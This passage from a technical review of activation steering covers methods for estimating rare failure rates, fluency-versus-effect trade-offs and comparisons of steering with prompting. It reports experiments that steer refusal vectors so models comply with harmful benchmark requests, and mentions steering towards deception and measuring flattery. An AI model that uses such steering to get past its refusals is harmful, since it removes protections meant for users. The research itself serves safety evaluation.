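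Floors are less of a problem when the aim is only to find an example, though they can still prevent the behaviour from appearing. A strict ratio cap c suits importance sampling better because it keeps the weight at or above 1/c at every token.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, estimates rare failures without weighting individual texts. It needs a second version of the model that fails more often, such as one with less safety training. The method has three steps:

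1. Average the two models' logits in various proportions, which gives a series of geometric mixtures.
2. Generate answers from the mixtures in which failure is common, and measure the failure rate in each.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to the original model.

For example, suppose the failure rate is 30% when the less safe model's share is 0.6, 3% at a share of 0.4 and 0.3% at 0.2. Each 0.2 reduction in the share cuts the rate tenfold, so the line predicts 0.03% for the original model, where the share is 0. All three measured rates are easier to check than a rate of 0.03%. The straight line is a pattern observed in experiments when failure rates were below 50%, and it has no theoretical guarantee.

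One test used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to predict which of them the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

This 30-fold saving is not directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving of Angell and colleagues. It is for separating two groups of requests, which a method can do well even if all its estimated rates are ten times too high. The importance-sampling baseline also drew its answers straight from the less safe model, without mixing, switching or a search for good settings.

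A more serious objection is that the less safe model may fail in different ways. Suppose the original model flatters the user in one answer out of 50,000 and leaves out an unwelcome correction in one out of 2,000. If the second model flatters often but always makes the correction, flattery will account for nearly all the failures at the measured points. Extrapolating the line will then give a failure rate of about one in 50,000, although the original model's total rate is 26 times that.

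### What happens when the failures differ

Importance sampling is correct on average but has the same weakness in practice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured this weakness in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write more secure code, then reversed and amplified the change in its logits until insecure code became common. They stopped before nearly every answer failed, because the logarithm of the failure rate no longer follows a straight line there.

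Their main method, score extrapolation, also extends a line but needs answers from only one point on the path. The failure rate at amplification α is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts. The slope of its logarithm is therefore

slope = average of d ln q(y)/dα over the failing texts y

The two models' logits give this derivative for every text. If the measured rate is R* and the target lies a distance δ back along the path, the estimate is R* · exp(−δ · slope). The researchers also reweighted the same texts by importance sampling. For comparison, they ran Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy search on the same path and reweighted a new batch of texts at the point this search selected.

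The table gives some of their results on functions that a language model had to complete. Each estimate is divided by the directly counted rate, so 1.00 is an exact match. Coverage is the share of the original failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and checkpoint | Counted rate | Score extrapolation | Importance sampling, same batch | Importance sampling, after search | Coverage |
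|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, later | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| 502, step 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| 502, step 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
| 329, earlier | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |
| 326, later | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 94% |
| 400, later | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 97% |

When coverage was high, importance sampling was the more accurate method, even for rates below one in 10,000. When coverage was low, its estimates could be off by a factor of more than 60. In one case the estimate was 11 times too high because one rare failure in the batch had a very large weight. Accuracy therefore depends less on how rare a behaviour is than on whether the altered model shows it in the same forms as the original.

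Score extrapolation was usually more robust to low coverage, but it has no guarantee either, because the amplified failures may respond to α differently from the failures that matter at the target. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, many of which were short code expressions. On the short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling after the search had a smaller typical error (a factor of 1.19, versus 1.36 for score extrapolation) but needed about four times as many labelled answers.

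These tests used one model, short pieces of code and a path between two sets of logits. A steering vector, especially with mixing and switching, might produce kinds of failure that this path missed. The direct counts in the table are also uncertain, since each is based on between 5 and 29 observed failures.

Researchers usually can't measure coverage, because they would first need a collection of the rare failures. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest calculating both estimates from the same batch and using importance sampling as a cross-check on score extrapolation. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust the result, as with the later checkpoint of task 329. But agreement doesn't prove the estimates are right. For task 502 at step 9, all three were too low by a factor of at least eight.

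## How much steering effect is left at acceptable fluency

Lowering the steering coefficient makes the text more fluent but weakens the behaviour. A fluency constraint is therefore worth using only if it keeps more of the behaviour than a lower coefficient does at the same fluency. Checking this requires results at many coefficients, but some comparisons between steering and prompting report only one.

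### Comparing curves instead of coefficients

The most informative way to compare steering methods is with trade-off curves. A researcher runs each method at a range of coefficients, scores the output for behaviour and fluency, and plots the behaviour score against the fluency score. A method whose curve is higher everywhere produces more of the behaviour at any level of fluency. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much fluency the user is willing to lose. Luo and colleagues used curves like these to check that their diffusion correction did more than weaken the steering.

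A fluency threshold turns the curve into a single number. The researcher picks a minimum fluency τ and reports the best behaviour score among the coefficients that meet it. The share of the effect that remains is then

retained effect = (B(τ) − B₀) / (B_max − B₀)

where B₀ is the unsteered model's behaviour score, B(τ) is the best score that meets the threshold, and B_max is the best score at any coefficient.

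Comparing methods at the same coefficient is unreliable because the coefficient can multiply vectors of different lengths. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from several datasets and recorded the lowest coefficient at which each vector changed a typical answer. These coefficients were similar when all the vectors were scaled to the same length. With the original vectors, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 for one model and benchmark, mainly because the vectors differed in length. Testing the original vectors at a coefficient of 1 would therefore have favoured the longest one, regardless of its direction.

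An invented example shows how much the choice of summary matters. Methods A and B each have three AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, and the last column gives the harmonic mean of each method's three scores, which is the benchmark's overall score.

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A, α = 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
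| A, α = 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| A, α = 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| B, α = 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| B, α = 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| B, α = 4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

B has the higher harmonic mean at α = 2, and A has the higher one at α = 4. With each method at its best coefficient, A has the higher plain average (1.43 against 1.40), but B has the higher harmonic mean (1.40 against 1.23). The plain average favours methods that do very little, since even the unsteered model scores 1.33. The harmonic mean avoids this by giving the unsteered model 0.

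The harmonic mean still sets one particular trade-off between behaviour and fluency, and users may want a different one. A is the only method with a setting that reaches a fluency of 1.8, but if 1.3 is enough, B expresses the concept more strongly than A (1.4 versus 1.1).

A method's overall score also depends on whether researchers take the harmonic mean for each answer and then average the results, as AxBench does, or average each of the three scores first. Suppose half of a method's answers lack the concept but are on topic and fluent (0, 2, 2), and the other half are full of the concept but off topic and broken (2, 0, 0). All three averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean. AxBench's approach gives 0, which is correct because no answer is usable.

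### What each threshold lets through

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone. For each vector they searched two layers and coefficients from 1 to 5, then refined the best coefficient in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with a mean coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

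Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, applied a similar rule to a task in which the model writes a question about a given topic. Steering determines which of seven kinds of question it writes, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise reported the best scores achieved while the mean rating for fluency and question format was at least 4.5 out of 5 on Llama 3.1 8B, or 4.9 on Gemma 2 9B.

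Bodin and colleagues limit the failure rate rather than an average, greying out the result at any steering dose where more than 10% of the answers degenerate.

The loosest standard for acceptable fluency comes from an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues a story based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) tested 224 combinations of layer and steering strength and kept only those with a mean coherence above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

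An average score can meet a threshold even if many answers fail, as long as the rest are perfect. The right-hand column gives the largest share of answers that could have the lowest possible score while the average still meets the threshold.

| Rule | Worst answers it could allow |
|---|---|
| Mean coherence of at least 75 out of 100 | 25% |
| Mean fluency and format of at least 4.5 out of 5 | 10% |
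| Mean fluency and format of at least 4.9 out of 5 | 2% |
| At most 10% of answers degenerate | 10% |
| Mean coherence above 2.5, on a scale from 1 to 5 | just under 63% |

These are limits, and real answers are rarely either perfect or worthless. They still show that "acceptable fluency" means something different in each study. The studies also use different judges, so a score of 75 from one may not match a score of 75 from another.

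Subbiah and colleagues tested each setting on only five questions while tuning, so one bad answer could lower the mean by as much as 20 points, and a poor setting could pass by luck. The small sample may help explain why some of their tuned vectors still produced incoherent text in the main test. Qwen2.5-7B had more incoherent outputs than Llama 3.1 8B, which had more traits that hardly appeared.

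Bullet points, formal tone and text in capitals were among the traits that steered well on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best on styles that affect the whole text and that the model already tends to use. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the vector acts on every token.

A setting that works on one task may not work on another. When the researchers moved the tuned vectors from short questions to summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. The two tests used different judges, which could account for part of the change. The researchers also combined up to four vectors at once. Each trait weakened as they added more, with all four combination methods they tried, and they had to tune the balance between traits and coherence each time.

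### When the requirement costs nothing

A fluency threshold doesn't reduce the steering effect if the behaviour reaches its maximum before the text loses fluency. We can compare two hypothetical vectors, using a judge that scores only the behaviour, not fluency.

| Dose | First vector: behaviour | First vector: degenerate | Second vector: behaviour | Second vector: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
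| 2 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | 0% | 25% | 4% |
| 6 | 100% | 2% | 45% | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 30% | 60% | 45% |

The choice of fluency limit matters much more for the second vector than for the first. For the first vector, a limit of 10% degenerate answers rules out only dose 8, and the behaviour had already reached 100% at a lower dose. Even allowing no degenerate answers would lower it by only five percentage points. For the second vector, a 10% limit reduces the behaviour from 60% to 25%, and a 20% limit reduces it to 45%.

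Refusal in Bodin and colleagues' experiments mostly resembles the first case. They steered Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones, using 100 prompts from each of five benchmarks. They counted a prompt as changed if at least one dose produced the opposite response in text that had not degenerated. The table compares a vector built from their whole collection of examples with one built from 256 selected examples. They selected the 256 using Min-K%++, a score that estimates whether a text was in the model's training data.

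| Model and vector | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Prompts lost to degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, whole collection | 94.9% | 99.7% | 2.2% |
| Tülu, selected examples | 94.9% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Llama, whole collection | 92.0% | 98.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama, selected examples | 29.2% | 68.7% | 40.9% |

On Tülu, the whole-collection vector failed to change the model's behaviour on about 11 of the 500 prompts (2.2%), the same share lost to degeneration. This suggests that nearly every response either showed the change or degenerated, so loss of fluency was the only thing limiting the steering effect, and it reduced the effect very little. In the last row, by contrast, the text often degenerated before the behaviour appeared.

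These figures overstate what a user would get, because they allow a different dose for every prompt. On Tülu, the lowest dose that changed the response to a HarmBench request had a median of 5, so dose 5 is enough for only about half of those requests. The rest need more, and at a higher dose the responses to some of the others may no longer be fluent. A user who must choose one dose in advance will therefore get less than 95%.

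In Morise's results on Llama, steering towards questions about consequences produced the right kind 97% of the time, with a fluency and format rating above 4.5. For questions about causes, the highest rate was about 70%, but the highest that met the threshold was 44%. Meeting the threshold therefore kept at most 63% of the steering effect, and less if the unsteered model already asked some questions about causes. Morise suggests that the model seldom asks about causes by itself, so steering has to push it further from its normal output. This is consistent with rarer behaviours needing a larger minimum KL divergence.

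### Steering against prompting

Prompting is easy to try and usually leaves text fluent, so it is the natural standard to compare steering against. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a version of the study cited earlier as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with simple role prompts. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the outputs showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

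| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on the first two kinds and did far worse on the others. Averaged over all behaviours, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44. The average steered answer would fail the threshold of Subbiah and colleagues by a wide margin.

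Bas and Novak do not state the coefficient behind these averages. They tested values from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the high end. If the averages cover that whole range, they include many settings too incoherent to use. The results are good evidence that role prompts are the safer default, but they do not show how strongly steering could bring out a personality trait at a coherence of 88.

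In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool, at its default strength. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", finds sparse-autoencoder features that separate funny from ordinary text, and changes their values while the model writes. They applied 14 such requests to 171 MMLU questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

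| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1 |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3 |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. But the prompt changed behaviour much less than Auto Steer did, so the two methods are at different points on the trade-off between steering effect and coherence. A crude way to weaken Auto Steer is to apply it to only a random share of requests. On the 8B model, applying it to 36% of requests would match the prompt's behaviour score, but coherence would be about 3.7, compared with 4.6 for the prompt, so prompting is clearly better there. On the 70B model,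 applying it to 4% of requests would be enough, and coherence would stay at about 4.9. The prompt had almost no effect on that model, so this comparison gives little evidence of which method would do better at a stronger effect.

The averages also mix different kinds of requests. Without steering, answers to academic questions already scored 4.9 for being professional but only 1.0 for humour. Most of the change and most of the damage came from emotional and creative styles that do not suit an exam question. Part of the fall in accuracy may reflect lost formatting, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

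Steering wins most clearly in studies that searched for a good setting. The table shows Morise's results on Gemma, where the format rating had to be at least 4.9. SDCV is an earlier way of choosing sparse-autoencoder features. Both steering methods act at layer 31.

| Question about | Morise's vectors | SDCV | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
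| Scope | 92.5% | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 94.0% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

Morise's vectors beat the prompt on five of the seven kinds of question. Their average lead is 13 points, but it falls to 3.5 without the questions about scope. Steering also had an advantage because each of its results is the best of up to 34 combinations of coefficient and feature budget, chosen on the same 200 topics used to score it. The prompt has only one result for each kind of question. Rewording the prompt about scope a few times might have closed much of the gap.

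Wei and colleagues wanted a model to follow the rise and fall of storm intensity in Conrad's novella over hundreds of passages. One of the artists rated every paragraph of the novella from calm to hurricane, and a linear probe trained on those ratings measured the output's intensity from the model's activations. The prompt described the required weather at each step. Adaptive steering generated a continuation with each of eight settings and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target, while static steering used one setting per step.

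| Method | Correlation with target | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | not given | 50% |
| Prompt | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The figure of 0.96 is partly circular because the probe both selected and scored the adaptive text. The artist therefore rated a shuffled sample without seeing the targets. His ratings correlated with the target at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting, which confirms a large difference. However, adaptive steering had eight attempts at each step and prompting had only one, so static steering is the fairer comparison with prompting. Static steering also followed the story much better than prompting did, but it produced 21 more degenerate passages per hundred.

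"Degenerate" here includes fluent text that drifts from the story and text in which the model starts writing like an assistant. Half of the unsteered passages were also degenerate, so the failures come partly from having a small model repeatedly continue its own output. Unsteered continuations were clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. A setting that passes a coherence test on single continuations can therefore do much worse in a long run.

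Macocco and colleagues also got mixed results, with prompting better at adding a concept and steering better at removing toxicity. How steering compares with prompting depends on the behaviour, the effort spent finding good settings and the quality of the steering vector.

### Would better vectors close the gap?

One reply to these results is that the vectors are poor and researchers should improve them before adding constraints. Bodin and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim. They changed only the dataset, keeping the method, layer and number of examples the same. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, the share of prompts changed on Tülu was 99% with examples from one safety dataset and 73% with examples from another. On Llama, the same datasets gave 96% and 67%.

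The datasets ranked in a similar order on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of them. The quality of the examples therefore seems to matter more than whether the model was trained on them. The researchers had expected a model's own training data to give the best vectors.

The poor Llama vector in the earlier table was built from examples of refusal and compliance that came from different mixes of datasets. One dataset supplied 41 of the 128 refusals but only 5 of the 128 examples of compliance, so the vector also captured differences between the datasets. Steering with it added a good deal of irrelevant change along with each unit of refusal, and the output broke down on 41% of the prompts, compared with about 4% for a vector built from the same number of randomly selected examples.

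Building the vector from more examples may also help. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before output quality collapsed. Across the 50 behaviours, the contrast between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.05), so it is a poor quick check of vector quality.

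A method can combine better vectors with a fluency constraint. Morise's method chooses features that move the model's activity towards that of the target texts, but excludes any feature that would move it too far from that of a reference set of texts. This exclusion is a fluency constraint applied before the vector is built. On Llama, the resulting vectors did better than SDCV for questions about evidence (85% against 49%) and alternatives (90% against 57%), but worse for questions about scope (50% against 73%). Loosening the exclusion did not consistently strengthen the behaviour or reduce fluency, so the experiment does not show how much the exclusion contributed.

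Constraints can also help when the vector stays the same, as with Luo and colleagues' correction and the informed per-token gates. Adding a prompt can improve steering too. In Sprejer and colleagues' test on the 8B model, prompting and Auto Steer together scored higher than Auto Steer alone on behaviour, coherence and accuracy. On the 70B model, the combination recovered only about half of the lost coherence and accuracy, and it halved the gain in behaviour.

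Both remedies may fail to close some gaps. To play Marie Curie convincingly, a model needs facts about her life, and Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply what the character knows. They tested only one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model, so their result doesn't show whether another layer or a larger model would do better. A constraint that only removes or weakens changes could not supply those facts either.

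### Real behaviour or broken text

The retained effect can look smaller than it is. If a judge gives credit to broken text, the highest score B_max includes unusable answers, and a fluency threshold that removes them appears to reduce the steering effect.

Simple arithmetic limits how large this error can be. If a share b of the answers shows the behaviour and a share d is degenerate, the share that is both fluent and on target lies between

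b − d (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of b and 1 − d

For the first invented vector, exactly 70% of the answers are usable at dose 8, where b is 100% and d is 30%, compared with 95% at dose 4. For the second vector, the usable share is between 15% and 55% at dose 8 and between 21% and 25% at dose 4. Keeping to dose 4 therefore appears to lose 35 points for the second vector, but the real loss could be as much as 34 points or nothing.

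The same reasoning applies to Sprejer and colleagues' results for humour on the 8B model. Mean coherence was 1.4 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least 60% of the answers must have scored 1, which the judge was told to give only to answers that ignore the question or consist of random words. Behaviour scores for styles of this kind typically rose to between 4 and 5. If humour averaged 4, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5 for humour, so at least 10% were rated both funny and incoherent. If it averaged 4.5, at least 35% were. The true overlap could be much larger, and much of the reported gain in humour may not be usable.

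In Bas and Novak's results, however, scores for most traits fell along with coherence at high coefficients, so the judge evidently did not reward badly broken text. Scores for a minority of traits, mainly formatting ones, kept rising as steering got stronger. A judge is most likely to reward broken text on these traits, because it can recognise capital letters or double spaces in nonsense.

Bodin and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge choose one of four labels: refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish. This meant an answer labelled gibberish could not also count as compliance. They then compared the judge with a separate classifier on 45,200 answers to harmful requests. The two agreed on 95% of the answers, and the classifier found 11.5% harmful, against 10.0% for the judge. Some broken text could still get through, since a judge may label an endlessly repeated apology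 as a refusal, so they checked each answer separately for degeneration before counting a prompt as changed.

Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the apparent steering effect comes from degenerate text. They trained a second probe to recognise such text and rejected the candidates it flagged before choosing among the rest. With the longest context, this cut the number of degenerate passages to between a third and a half of its earlier level, and the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Part of the lost correlation did not reflect real control, because the first probe had sometimes classified text that drifted away from the story as calm weather. The rest may be a real loss of control, since rejecting candidates leaves fewer to choose from. Rejecting the same number at random would have shown how much of the drop came from having fewer candidates.
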